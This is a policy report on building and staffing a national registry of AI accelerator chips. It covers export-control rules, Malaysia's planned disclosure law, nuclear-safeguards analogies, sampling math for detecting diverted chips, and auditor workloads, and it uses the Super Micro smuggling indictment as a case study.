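# Staffing, skills and costs of a credible national compute registry

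## What a national compute registry is and who would run it

A national compute registry is a state's record of which advanced AI chips are on its territory, where they are and who holds them. These chips, called accelerators, are used in data centers to train and run AI models. The best-known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) made by the American company Nvidia. Training a leading model takes thousands of accelerators working together, and the United States bars the sale of the most advanced ones to China. Governments therefore want to know where the chips go after delivery. The question is most pressing for host states, the countries where the data centers are located.

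Keeping such a record accurate requires staff to receive the declarations, open the server cabinets, compare electricity meter readings with equipment lists and follow up on any discrepancies. It is an open question how many people this would take, what skills they would need and how much it would cost, and no state appears to have published a staffing plan that covers this.

### What the registry holds and does

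Each entry describes one accelerator and gives its serial number, model, site, holder and the date of each change. The serial number matters most, because inspectors who only counted chips would miss an operator (the company that runs the data center) showing them the same thousand chips at two sites a week apart. The holder needs a separate field because the operator often does not own the machines in its building. In a colocation center, for example, tenants rent space and power and bring their own servers. Dates matter because accelerators fail and go back to the manufacturer, change owners, or sit in a warehouse until the building is ready.

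A national compute registry has to check the hardware declarations it receives, because otherwise the state has only unverified claims. If an operator declares the arrival of 1,024 accelerators, in 128 servers of eight, registry staff log the declaration and compare it with the customs entry and the seller's delivery record. If the seller shipped 136 servers, the declaration is 64 accelerators short and staff have to ask why. Later, an inspector visits the site and compares the book inventory (the stock that should be there according to the records) with the physical inventory (the stock actually there). An investigator follows up any discrepancy to find out whether the missing machines are in repair, in another building or in another country. The registry then reports to its own government, and perhaps to the foreign authority that licensed the export.

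Other records overlap with the registry but don't replace it. The state that the chips came from holds the export-licence file, which shows what an exporter had permission to ship and to whom. That file usually ends at delivery, but the host state needs to track the chips after that.

A data-center energy register records megawatts. In Singapore, for example, a law passed by parliament on 7 October 2026 requires operators to have a licence for any data center with a critical IT load of at least 3 megawatts, as CNA's *MPs back tighter data centre regulations but raise questions on competitiveness, sustainability* reports. Stricter security rules start at 10 megawatts. About two-thirds of the country's roughly 70 data centers will need a licence, according to The Business Times' *Singapore tables Digital Infrastructure Bill following industry feedback, pledges to streamline implementation*,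 and their operators will have to record sustainability figures and report certain incidents to the Infocomm Media Development Authority, the digital regulator. The same thresholds would apply to a hall of accelerators and a hall of ordinary web servers with the same load. A compute registry could still use the list of sites, the named contact at each, and a licence that the state can withdraw.

The operator's own asset database comes closest to a registry in content, since a competent operator tracks its equipment by serial number. But the company under inspection controls that database, and in a colocation center the landlord's database may leave out the tenants' machines.

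### The nuclear model

The division of labor comes from nuclear safeguards. Nuclear plant operators keep accounts of their nuclear material. A state system of accounting and control (SSAC), the national body and rules behind those accounts, consolidates and checks the operators' figures and sends them to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA verifies them with its own inspectors, seals and measurements.

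A compute registry would do for AI chips what the SSAC does for nuclear material. Its task is easier in one respect: accelerators are separate objects, so the book inventory should match the physical inventory exactly, whereas a plant that handles uranium as powder or liquid always has some measurement error. However, no international agency verifies chip accounts, as one does for nuclear material. The outside party with the strongest interest in them is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that administers export controls on AI chips.

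The Megaspeed case gives an idea of how outside checking works in the meantime. US authorities suspect Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, of diverting Nvidia chips to China, which the company denies. Commerce Department agents made on-site checks with Singapore law enforcement, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*. They were investigating one company under suspicion, whereas an IAEA inspector arrives on a schedule to test a set of accounts.

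### What the United States asks of overseas data centers

BIS once ran a scheme with several of a registry's features, the Data Center Validated End User authorization. *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), published in the Federal Register, sets out its terms. The scheme, created in October 2024, allowed a data-center company that passed a security review to receive controlled chips without a separate licence for each shipment. The company had to report to BIS every six months, and BIS could require a current inventory of the controlled items it had received, the dates it received them, how it used the computing power and a list of its customers. It also had to accept on-site reviews by US officials, and it could move chips within the country only to another of its own authorized locations. The host government had to give the US government assurances about safe and secure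 use.

In January 2025 BIS split the scheme into two authorizations, as Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes. The universal authorization let US and certain allied companies build in most of the world, and the national one let other companies build in specified places up to a specified scale. Companies with the universal authorization had to keep at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied and partner countries, which BIS could hardly check without an inventory.

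The scheme had gaps as a model for a host state. It covered only companies that chose to apply, its reports went to Washington, and the Federal Register's list of report contents does not include serial numbers. But it tracked what companies held as well as what sellers shipped.

On 16 November 2026, BIS released an interim final rule on remote access to advanced semiconductors, which took effect three days later. The rule withdraws the Data Center authorization and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, a January 2025 framework that BIS had never enforced. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirm the withdrawal.

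Duties that depend on who uses the chips have replaced it. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers covered accelerators now needs a licence if they know that the chips are going to a data center that gives certain foreign companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP), the US government's measure of a chip's computing power. These companies have their headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a group of countries that includes China. Capacity across linked sites counts toward the same total. The Vanguard USA (2026) cites a TechCrunch calculation that 12 million TPP is roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips.

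The duty continues after delivery. If a data center operator lawfully imports chips and later rents too much of their capacity to such a customer, BIS treats the change as a new transfer, even though the chips have not moved. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) reports that operators already providing a "significant volume" of computing power to these customers must have a licence by 17 February 2027, and that the rule does not define "significant volume". Suppliers must find out how a foreign data center operator checks its customers. If the operator cannot or will not tell them enough, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of the forbidden use.

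Applying a threshold of this kind requires knowing how many accelerators of each model serve each customer. A registry would hold this information, but the rule leaves each company to assemble it alone. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects that companies will have to devise their own way of measuring TPP across their whole customer base.

The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved parties. Recipients headquartered in the US are exempt in the first five countries if monthly reports are filed. According to the National Law Review, these reports must give the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product and its stock code, the TPP, the quantity and the date. That is more information about each sale than Malaysia, for example,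 now collects. But because the reports record sales, they cannot show whether a chip that arrived in January is still in the building in June. The National Law Review's summary does not mention serial numbers or sending a copy of the reports to the host state.

### Malaysia's planned disclosure law

Malaysia has announced something closer to a host-state registry, though it does not yet have one. Its current law covers chips leaving the country. Since 14 July 2025, companies have needed a permit to export, transship or carry in transit high-performance AI chips of US origin, under the Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry's statement *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025). Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* explains that the exporter compares its product with a technical specification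 and, if the shipment might involve a restricted activity, sends a form to the ministry's Strategic Trade Secretariat at least 30 days ahead. The secretariat then replies by email to say whether a permit is necessary. This system does not record chips that enter the country and stay there, or chips that are smuggled out without the form.

On 12 November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the government would require data centers to disclose operating information, including their electricity use and the number of GPUs they import, as The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) reports from the national news agency Bernama. Companies planning new centers would also have to name the operator and location, according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new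 law using data center power consumption* notes that the minister did not say whether companies would have to report GPU models and serial numbers, or whether officials would inspect sites. A GPU count without models or serial numbers would be hard to reconcile with other records.

Later that month the minister narrowed the plan, telling The Star that only GPUs under US export controls would count, in a report carried by The Straits Times as *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). This reduces the paperwork but makes it more important that somebody can tell controlled chips from uncontrolled ones. The Digital Ministry is drafting a data-center bill, which it expects to bring to Parliament in 2027 if the government approves. Until then the trade ministry is gathering customer information from operators who have never had to give it. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB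 Research, told the same newspaper that confidentiality agreements bind most of these operators and that colocation operators may know little about the final user.

The case of Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, showed how little law or evidence the government had to act on. The ministry describes Speedmatrix as a data-center tenant that brought in its own servers and chips, according to *Govt Urges Transparency From NVIDIA Regarding Its Corporate Partners*. On 12 November Johari said he had no plans to investigate the company and could not see which law would apply if it had bought the GPUs for its own use. The same day he told reporters that some tenants had rented space in Malaysian data centers, imported GPUs and then re-exported them, according to Malaysiakini's *政府将立法监管数据中心，研究取缔管制晶片再出口* (2026). By the end of the week the government said it was looking into whether chips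 had left the country. On 18 November Johari said Malaysia had not yet received evidence of re-exports in breach of US rules and needed names and shipping manifests before it could act, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*.

These statements are hard to reconcile, but each relies on records that others keep. Johari has urged Nvidia to be open about its buyers and has also told the US authorities that they can always ask Malaysia to confirm where chips are. Without its own inventory, Malaysia could do little more than pass on what operators and sellers tell it.

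### Which agency would run it

Responsibility in Malaysia is split among several government bodies. The trade minister announced the disclosures, and the Digital Ministry is writing the bill. The two ministries co-chair a Data Centre Task Force that also includes the Energy Commission, the water and communications regulators and the digital-economy agency, according to The Vibes (2025). None of them appears to have said how many people would handle the declarations.

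Each candidate to run the registry has some of the information or expertise it needs. Customs sees the hardware only when it arrives. The energy regulator has access to consumption data. The trade ministry runs the permit system and knows the export-control law, but it also tries to attract data center investment. Data centers made up 35.2% of the value of all investments that Malaysia approved between January and September 2026, according to The Straits Times. An office that has to tell a large investor that 500 chips are missing should not report to the minister who invited that investor. Under nuclear law, states are supposed to keep the regulator separate from the promoters of nuclear power for much the same reason.

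The most promising candidate to run a national compute registry is probably the body that licenses data centers, where a state has one. It can make the license conditional on truthful declarations and access for inspectors, and get import and electricity data from the agencies that already collect them. Singapore's digital regulator will soon have most of these powers, but it would still lack staff who know how to count chips and a legal duty to count them.

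### A large stock that nobody can identify

Host states can gain accelerators faster than they gain expertise. The reference state, an invented host state, has 25 data-center sites, 200,000 accelerators and 400 megawatts of load. That comes to 8,000 accelerators per site and 2 kilowatts per accelerator, including cooling and the rest of the server. Real host states may already be in this range. *Malaysia’s data centres using only half of approved power, water capacity* (Choy, 2026) reports that Malaysian data centers were drawing 1,102 megawatts in April 2026, out of 2,050 approved. If between a fifth and a half of the power drawn served accelerators at 2 kilowatts each, the country would hold roughly 110,000 to 275,000 of them. The share is an assumption, so this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. The number will rise as more data centers open. *Strict environmental conditions imposed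 on data centres, says Malaysian PM Anwar*, in The Straits Times, reports that the 117 projects Malaysia has approved would need about 23,500 megawatts on completion, and that only 55 of them are running.

A state can reach this position without needing to employ anyone who can open a server, find the accelerator modules and check their labels against the declared model. The building is approved by planning, power and water authorities, whose staff understand land, cables and pipes. Customs officers clear the servers as computer equipment, based on the description in the paperwork. Until recently, the exporting country decided which chips could go where, and Malaysia's 2025 permit still relies on the exporter to classify its own goods.

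No official appears to have admitted that Malaysia, or any other particular state, has no such employee. That is an inference from how these procedures work and from what the state's ministers say they do not know. The people who can certainly do the job are those who install and repair the machines, and they work for the operators, server makers and chip companies, whose declarations and sales records the registry would have to check.

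## What makes a registry credible: how many missing chips it must detect

The number of inspectors and investigators a state must hire depends on the smallest loss they must detect. If a whole hall of servers disappears, one visitor will notice. To detect a single missing chip among 200,000, inspectors would have to read almost every chip label in the country, and some of the chips would have moved before they finished.

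To be credible, a registry must be able to detect a diversion of a stated size with a stated probability, such as 1,000 missing accelerators with a probability of 90%. It must also give people outside the host state reason to believe its findings, even though the state earns money from the data centers it inspects. Hiring more inspectors makes a loss easier to detect but does little to persuade a foreign government that the inspectors would report it.

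The detection threshold is the number of missing or undeclared accelerators that the registry is meant to detect. The detection probability is the chance that one round of checks reveals a diversion that large. Nobody can judge whether ten inspectors are too many or too few until a state has set both. The IAEA also sets its detection goals first when it plans inspections of nuclear material. As Krieger and Burr explain in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation for Attribute Testing*, it measures an inspection by the probability of finding at least one defective item when enough items are defective to supply a "significant quantity", roughly the amount needed for one bomb. It calculates the sample size from that quantity.

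### The reference state in detail

The reference state has 200,000 accelerators, with 30,000 at each of five large data centers and 2,500 at each of twenty smaller ones. At 2 kilowatts per accelerator, a large site draws 60 megawatts and a small site draws 5 megawatts. The large sites hold three-quarters of the chips, but a team that visits every site once makes four out of five of its visits to small sites.

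### How many chips inspectors have to check

Suppose inspectors draw serial numbers at random from the book inventory and look for each chip. Let N be the number of accelerators in the book, M the number missing, and n the number inspectors check. The state accepts a probability β of overlooking the diversion, so a detection probability of 90% means β is 0.1.

The inspectors overlook the diversion only if every missing chip falls outside their sample. For the first missing chip, the chance of that is 1 − n/N. If it does fall outside, the chance for the next one is 1 − n/(N − 1), and so on down to the last, for which it is 1 − n/(N − M + 1). Multiplying these M terms gives β. The denominators run evenly from N down to N − M + 1, so their average is N − (M − 1)/2, and using this average in every term turns the long product into a power:

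β ≈ (1 − n / (N − (M − 1)/2))^M

Solving for n gives the sample size:

n ≈ (1 − β^(1/M)) × (N − (M − 1)/2)

For 1,000 missing chips and a 90% detection probability, β^(1/M) is about 0.9977, so the first bracket is 0.0023. The second is 199,500.5. Their product is about 460 chips, or one in every 435 in the country. Other thresholds give very different workloads in the same state:

| Missing accelerators (M) | Ratio N/M | Chips to check for 90% | Chips to check for 95% |
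|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 40 | 90 | 120 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 460 | 600 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 4,550 | 5,900 |
| 10 | 20,000 | 41,100 | 51,800 |
| 1 | 200,000 | 180,000 | 190,000 |

Unless only a handful of chips are missing, a registry needs about 2.3 × N/M checks for a 90% chance of detection and 3 × N/M for 95%. Moving from 90% to 95% therefore takes about 30% more checks, while lowering the threshold M from 1,000 missing chips to 100 takes ten times as many. Leaving travel aside, a team that could finish the checks for the 1,000-chip threshold in a month would need about ten months for the 100-chip threshold.

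If a country grows to a million accelerators and keeps the threshold at 1,000 missing chips, the same ratio means inspectors would have to check about 2,300 chips a round. Raising the threshold to 5,000 would keep the number at 460, but the state would then be agreeing to overlook losses five times as large. Malaysia's approved projects would need about twenty times the power its data centers were drawing in April 2026, so a host state may face this choice within a few years of opening its registry.

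A smuggler who stays below the threshold still risks detection. Checking 460 chips gives a 68% chance of detecting a loss of 500 and a 21% chance of detecting a loss of 100. The chance of detection grows with each round if the chips stay missing and each round uses a fresh sample. Two rounds would give a 99% chance of detecting a loss of 1,000.

### Where the simple formula goes wrong

The calculation assumes that every chip in the book is equally likely to be selected. A random sample of 460 would include about 69 chips at each large site and about six at each small one. The sample should include the small sites even though the five large ones hold most of the stock. Each small site has 2,500 accelerators, enough to lose 1,000 and go on operating, and there is no chance of detecting a diversion from a site that nobody visits.

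Packaging also affects the sample size, because accelerators often come in servers of eight and a smuggler is likely to take the whole server. Inspectors could save time by opening 58 servers and reading all eight labels in each, for a total of 464 chips. But if 125 of the state's 25,000 servers were missing, a sample of 58 would include one of them only about 25% of the time. The inspectors would have to look for about 455 different servers to raise that chance to 90%.

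Inspectors also have to recognise a false chip when they see one. *Pooled samples and eDNA-based detection can facilitate the "clean trade" of aquatic animals* gives a version of the sampling formula for imperfect tests, such as a swab that misses an infection. If inspectors recognise four false chips in five, the sample has to grow from 460 to about 575. No sample is large enough if they never recognise a good fake, such as the dummy servers in a smuggling indictment that Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*.

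Finally, some chips have more computing power than others. The IAEA's formula treats all the items in a group as equally heavy. Jaech and Donoho (1989), in *Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous*, pointed out that items usually vary somewhat and suggested how to adjust the sample. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA’s inspection sampling plans* models a diverter who empties as few items as possible to get a significant quantity. Similarly, a chip smuggler might take only the newest model. A registry that covers several generations of hardware should therefore set the threshold in computing power and sample each model separately.

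### What sampling cannot find

All these figures apply only to declared chips. A random sample from the registry can't include a chip that was never registered, and inspectors who visit every declared site won't find an undeclared warehouse.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reports that the IAEA's older safeguards concentrated on declared nuclear facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq came close to developing nuclear weapons in spite of inspections. Governments responded by strengthening the system so that inspectors can investigate suspect sites much more readily, often after a tip from a national intelligence agency. Baker finds no known major failure of the strengthened system. A registry that only checks a sample of the chips it has on record would be closer to the older system.

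Checks that start outside the registry can close some of the gap. Inspectors can pick racks at random and check whether the chips in them are registered, which reveals undeclared chips at declared sites. Registry staff can also draw serial numbers from customs entries or sellers' delivery records and ask where those chips are now. The same formula applies, with N as the number of chips delivered.

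To detect missing chips, the registry needs delivery records with serial numbers. US licence applications and export filings give quantities and end users, as Avellar and Grunewald note, and general US record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs. Chips smuggled into the country under a false description may not be on any list. Finding those chips takes electricity data, informants or luck, however many labels the registry checks.

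### Ordinary discrepancies

Most mismatches that inspectors find will have an innocent explanation. Chips fail, technicians replace them, and the paperwork arrives late.

The best figures on replacement come from Delta, a computing system at the University of Illinois with 1,056 Nvidia GPUs. *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) followed 448 A100s for 895 days and 608 of the newer H100s for 146 days. Staff replaced four A100s that would no longer start and two H100s with memory faults. Those six replacements in 11.7 million GPU-hours equal a rate of about 0.45% a year. At that rate, the reference state would replace about 900 chips a year, almost as many as the 1,000 missing chips the registry must detect.

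Six events are too few to give a precise rate. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.16% to 0.98%, or from 330 to nearly 2,000 chips a year in the reference state. The rate also leaves out the testing period before the system opened, when faults were much more frequent. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* by Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), an earlier version of the study, reports serious memory errors in six of 848 GPUs, mostly during testing, and that staff probably replaced the affected chips. At the same rate, a new site with 30,000 accelerators would replace about 210 of them just as the registry was making its first entries.

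Other systems have had higher failure rates, though a failure often ends in a restart, with the chip left in place. TrendForce relays an estimate of about 9% a year, based on interruptions during Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's experience of hardware failures at 2–5% a month, many of which needed vendor repair. *GATE* (2025) reports that GPUs in the Titan supercomputer, which ran from 2012 to 2019, failed about 0.3 times a year each, but that hardware is old and had a known run of early failures. Still, 0.45% may well be too low for a commercial site that runs its chips harder than a university does.

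Each unlogged replacement leaves the registry with an entry for a chip that has been removed and no entry for the chip that replaced it. If operators in the reference state reported replacements once a year, 900 serial numbers would be out of date just before the report, and a sample of 460 would turn up 2.1 mismatches on average even without any theft. A diversion of 1,000 chips would add 2.3. Inspectors who found two or three mismatches could not tell from the number alone whether the cause was theft or late reporting.

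Prompt logging nearly removes the problem. If operators log each swap within seven days, no more than about 17 serial numbers are out of date at any time, and the chance of a false alarm in a round falls from 87% to 4%. With a 30-day deadline, the chance is about 16%. A tighter threshold needs better records, because a sample of 4,550 chips would include at least one of those 17 outdated entries about a third of the time.

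The log must also show where the old chip went. Otherwise an operator could sell several hundred working accelerators a year and record them as failures. Registry staff can prevent the easiest version of this fraud by requiring a return number and confirming it with the manufacturer.

Operators' own logs may need work before a registry can use them. *Scalable Structural Estimation of Networked Infrastructure* (2026) draws on maintenance records for 14,344 GPU locations. Its researchers first had to resolve overlapping installation and removal records so that no location held two GPUs at once. When technicians had moved a GPU to another location and reused it, the researchers kept only its first location. That is a sensible way to clean data for a statistical study, but a registry would have to investigate the entries they dropped.

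Inspectors will also find chips that are present but not working. In a 2,880-GPU production cluster described in *InfiniteHBD* (2025), 3.83% of the eight-GPU servers were faulty at any given time. At that rate, about 18 of the 460 sampled chips would be in faulty servers. Inspectors could read the labels on those chips but might not be able to switch them on to confirm what they are.

### The nuclear idea of material unaccounted for

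Nuclear accountants call the gap between the records and the stock "material unaccounted for" (MUF). It is the opening inventory plus what came in, minus what went out and what is there at the end. At plants that process uranium or plutonium, MUF is hardly ever zero, partly because some of the material sticks to pipes and filters. In 2005, 29.6 kilograms of plutonium were unaccounted for at Sellafield, a British nuclear site. The UK's Atomic Energy Authority said such figures were within the accuracy expected at that kind of plant and that there was no evidence of a real loss.

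Nuclear inspectors therefore have to judge whether a gap is larger than measurement error can explain. *The impact of metrology study sample size on uncertainty in IAEA safeguards* (2016) describes how the IAEA combines the operator's figure for material unaccounted for (MUF) with its own measurements to look for diversion.

A large data center that starts the year with 30,000 accelerators, receives 1,200 and sends 150 back to the manufacturer should have 31,050 on record. If a full count finds 31,010, either 40 chips are somewhere else or the records are wrong. No discrepancy is small enough for the registry to reasonably ignore, although it may not have enough staff to pursue every case.

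Serial numbers give more information than that total. A net gap of 40 could mean that 90 listed chips are absent and 50 unlisted ones are present. Inspectors can detect this by comparing serial numbers instead of only counting chips, whereas losses and gains of plutonium, which is measured in kilograms, can cancel out unnoticed. The registry should report the numbers of absent and unlisted chips, along with the number of cases still open from earlier rounds.

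### Who should set the threshold

Neither the host state nor the country that supplies the chips is well placed to set the threshold alone. The host state has an interest in a high threshold, which is cheap to meet and disturbs few investors. The supplying country wants a low one and doesn't pay for the inspectors.

The US rule on remote access sets a limit of roughly 750 H100 or H200 chips, which could serve as a reference point. Detecting a loss of 750 chips in the reference state with 90% probability would take about 610 checks a round. If the state's chips were twice as powerful, 375 would reach the same limit, and the sample would double to about 1,220. However, the limit concerns who may use a data center, and BIS did not design it as a standard for national inventories.

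A threshold that works for one state may be too high if several states use it. If ten host states each lost 900 chips without noticing, and one buyer got them all, that buyer would have 9,000, enough for the kind of cluster that trains a leading model. Host states therefore have reason to agree on one threshold, like the IAEA's significant quantity, and to set it well below the number of chips that would be dangerous in one place.

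For the reference state, a 90% chance of detecting 1,000 missing accelerators is a defensible starting target. It is close to the American limit and workable if operators log their swaps within a week. Starting at 100 would require ten times as many checks, and many of the mismatches would be clerical errors because the records are still new. Baker observes that the strongest nuclear verification systems all followed weaker ones, so the host and supplier governments could reasonably agree to begin at 1,000 and lower the figure once the records are in order.

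### Why outsiders would believe the findings

A foreign government has to consider that the registry might find missing chips and not disclose it. Without an international inspectorate for chips, any outside check has to be small enough for a foreign agency or an invited observer to carry out.

If registry staff had invented 46 of their 460 results without visiting the chips, an outsider who rechecked just 22 of the 460 at random would have about a 90% chance of picking at least one invented result. The outsider might still be unable to prove that it was invented, because the chip may well be where staff recorded it.

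Deliberate concealment is much harder to catch. When 1,000 chips are missing, an honest round of 460 checks finds only two or three of them, so a dishonest office could hide the loss by altering two or three lines. To have a 90% chance of detecting the loss independently, the outsider would need to check another 460 chips. If the outsider checked 46 chips a round, the chance of detection would be 21% each time, and it would take ten rounds to reach 90%.

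Having an outsider, such as a foreign agency, take part in the original round of inspections is cheaper because the host state would not have to pay for a second set of inspectors. The agency could choose the serial numbers, reveal them only once the inspectors have arrived, and send an observer who sees the results when they do. The host state would give up some control over its own inspections, which may be difficult politically.

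Outsiders can also use the replacement log to check a site's record-keeping. At the rate found at Delta, a site with 30,000 accelerators would replace about 135 a year. If it reported none, the most likely explanation would be that nobody was keeping the log.

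## Hardware inventory auditors: tasks, skills and days of work

The registry's hardware inventory auditors look for the sampled chips. Two auditors could check the 460 chips in a round in about four weeks if the chips were all in one hall. In the reference state, however, the chips are in 25 buildings, and the auditors spend most of their time preparing visits, travelling and writing reports.

Avellar and Grunewald set out a procedure for on-site inspections by BIS, or by private auditors whom BIS would accredit. A host state could adopt most of it unchanged. They would reserve inspections mainly for high-risk exports because each one takes so much labor. That makes sense for an American agency that has to track chips all over the world, but a host state with 25 sites can visit every one.

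### A visit from the paperwork to the report

The auditors prepare in the office before they travel. The operator sends them the export licence, the end-use statement (the buyer's declaration of what the chips are for), a list of serial numbers, a rack map, the logs of what arrived and left, and the names and credentials of everyone who will accompany them. The auditors compare the serial numbers with the book inventory and check that the racks have room for the declared servers. If an operator declares 128 servers but its map has room for only 100, the auditors can ask about the discrepancy before the visit. The size of the building is useful evidence even if the records are poor. Avellar and Grunewald point out that an auditor who expects a very large number of chips and finds a site that could not hold them has probably found a violation.

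On arrival, the auditors check the identity of each company representative against the list. They hand over the random sample of serial numbers only after this check, so that nobody has time to prepare those servers. They also pick a few racks to search for chips the operator never declared.

A technician employed by the operator leads the auditors to each server. The accelerators sit inside the case, usually under large heat sinks, and opening the case takes time and risks damage. If the server is running, the auditors therefore read the label on the outside and get the chips' serial numbers from the server's management software. Either can be false, because anyone can move a label and the operator controls the software.

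Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes a similar weakness in the counters that record how much computing an Nvidia H100 has done. The counters were designed for debugging, so anyone with access to the firmware, the low-level software that runs a device, can reach them.

Attestation gives better proof that a chip is present than a serial number sticker, which can be attached to an empty box. The auditor's laptop sends the chip a fresh random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored inside it, and the laptop checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers for screening and attestation for confirmation, since attestation takes more time and equipment.

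A valid signature proves that the right chip answered, but not that the chip is in the rack. A dishonest operator could relay the random number over the network to the real chip in another country. To rule this out, the auditors can have the technician unplug the server from the network and connect the laptop directly to it. That interrupts the server's work, so they would probably do it for only a few of the sampled servers on each visit. An operator could still cheat on the servers left connected, but would need working stand-ins in the racks and a hidden link to the missing chips, which is much harder than moving stickers.

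The auditors also examine labels for signs of tampering and confirm that the equipment works. They take photographs that record the time and place and upload them to the site's file with screenshots of the matching inventory records. In the final report, they list the serial numbers they verified, any discrepancies, and the operator's explanations and corrections, and state whether the registry should investigate further. The office can use the report when the operator's licence comes up for renewal.

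### The Super Micro indictment

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to Super Micro Computer, a California company that builds AI servers, with conspiring to divert servers to China. They are Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder who sat on the board, Ruei-Tsang Chang, a general manager in the Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* gives the prosecutors' account and states that the charges are allegations.

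Prosecutors allege that the men had a Southeast Asian company buy about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use, and that the company then had servers repacked in unmarked boxes and sent to China. To hide this from Super Micro's compliance staff, the group allegedly staged thousands of non-working replica servers. Prosecutors say it put some in a rented warehouse for a Super Micro audit in August 2025 and later showed some of the same ones at a US Commerce Department inspection.

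Prosecutors say that before that inspection, Sun and another broker used a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers and attach them to the replicas and their boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded them. The Justice Department does not say whether the replicas fooled the inspectors.

According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), the indictment also alleges that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor, worked with the customer to manage access during audits, and helped produce false leases so that the customer would appear to have enough data-center space. Avellar and Grunewald write that one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm.

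Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. The details about the replicas come from the indictment, not his plea, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, reports that the court will sentence Sun in September 2027 and that Chang has not appeared in court. Liaw pleaded not guilty in April, according to Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026). Rubenfeld (2026), in *Supermicro co-founder’s US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*, puts Liaw's trial in March 2027.

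Super Micro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme. Fortune (2026) reports that the company dismissed some sales, technical support and business development employees after an internal investigation. Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion* reports that Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry said on 13 November that it was also investigating the company.

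### What the allegations mean for an inspection

If the prosecutors are right, auditors could have counted 4,000 replica servers and read their stickers without finding anything wrong, because the stickers were genuine. Against fraud on this scale, a few thorough checks are more useful than thousands of quick ones. If half the servers in a warehouse were replicas, auditors who picked four at random and tried to switch them on would have a 94% chance of finding at least one replica.

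Thorough checks are harder in a warehouse, which rarely has the power and cooling that a large AI server needs. The auditors may have to seal a server in its box, follow it to the nearest data center and watch a technician connect it, which could take half a day. The registry could reduce the number of these tests by limiting how long accelerators may stay in storage. This would also keep smugglers from using storage as an excuse for servers that nobody can switch on.

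The alleged false leases show why auditors should confirm documents with someone other than the company that supplied them. For example, an auditor can call the landlord to check whether a tenant has room for 1,000 servers. To avoid "friendly" auditors, the registry should send auditors in pairs, change the pairs often, and choose them without input from the operator or the seller.

The time per chip depends on what the check involves. Reading and photographing an outside label might take two auditors five minutes, including the walk to the rack. If they also run attestation and look for tampering, 15 minutes is more realistic. If the server is faulty or switched off and a technician has to open it, the check might take 45 minutes. These are estimates because there seem to be no published timings for AI chip inspections. A registry should replace these estimates with its own figures after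 its first few visits.

### Building up the workload

A scheduled visit takes two auditors four days each. They spend a day on documents, a day travelling, a day at the site and a day on the report. The site day covers the identity checks, a walk through the halls and the racks that the auditors pick themselves. Two visits a year to each of the reference state's 25 sites therefore take:

25 sites × 2 visits × 2 auditors × 4 days = 400 person-days

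The number of auditors depends on how many days each can spend on inspections. A full-time employee works about 220 days a year, but training, illness, meetings and routine questions from operators take up many of them. If 80 days remain, which is plausible in a new office where everyone is still learning, the registry needs five auditors for the visits. At 120 days it needs 3.3, and at 160 days, which would require experienced auditors and good support staff, it needs 2.5.

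Checking the sample adds only about 83 person-days a year. Auditors check 920 chips a year over two rounds. Each chip takes two people 15 minutes, which comes to 77 person-days at six working hours a day in the halls. Opening the faulty servers, which would hold about 18 of the chips in each round, adds another six. About three-quarters of the extra time is spent at the five large sites. Two auditors need almost three days to check 69 chips at a large site and an hour and a half to check six at a small one.

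Scheduled visits give a dishonest operator time to prepare, so the registry also needs some visits at a few hours' notice. Ten a year would be enough for every site to expect one within a few years, and the auditors could use more of them on operators with poor records. Two auditors need only three days for each of these visits because they skip most of the document review.

Investigations are the hardest item to predict. A budget of 12 a year at five person-days each would cover ordinary cases, such as a server that turns out to be in repair or a delivery the operator logged under the wrong site. A serious smuggling case could occupy two auditors for months, and the office would have to postpone visits or borrow investigators from customs or the police.

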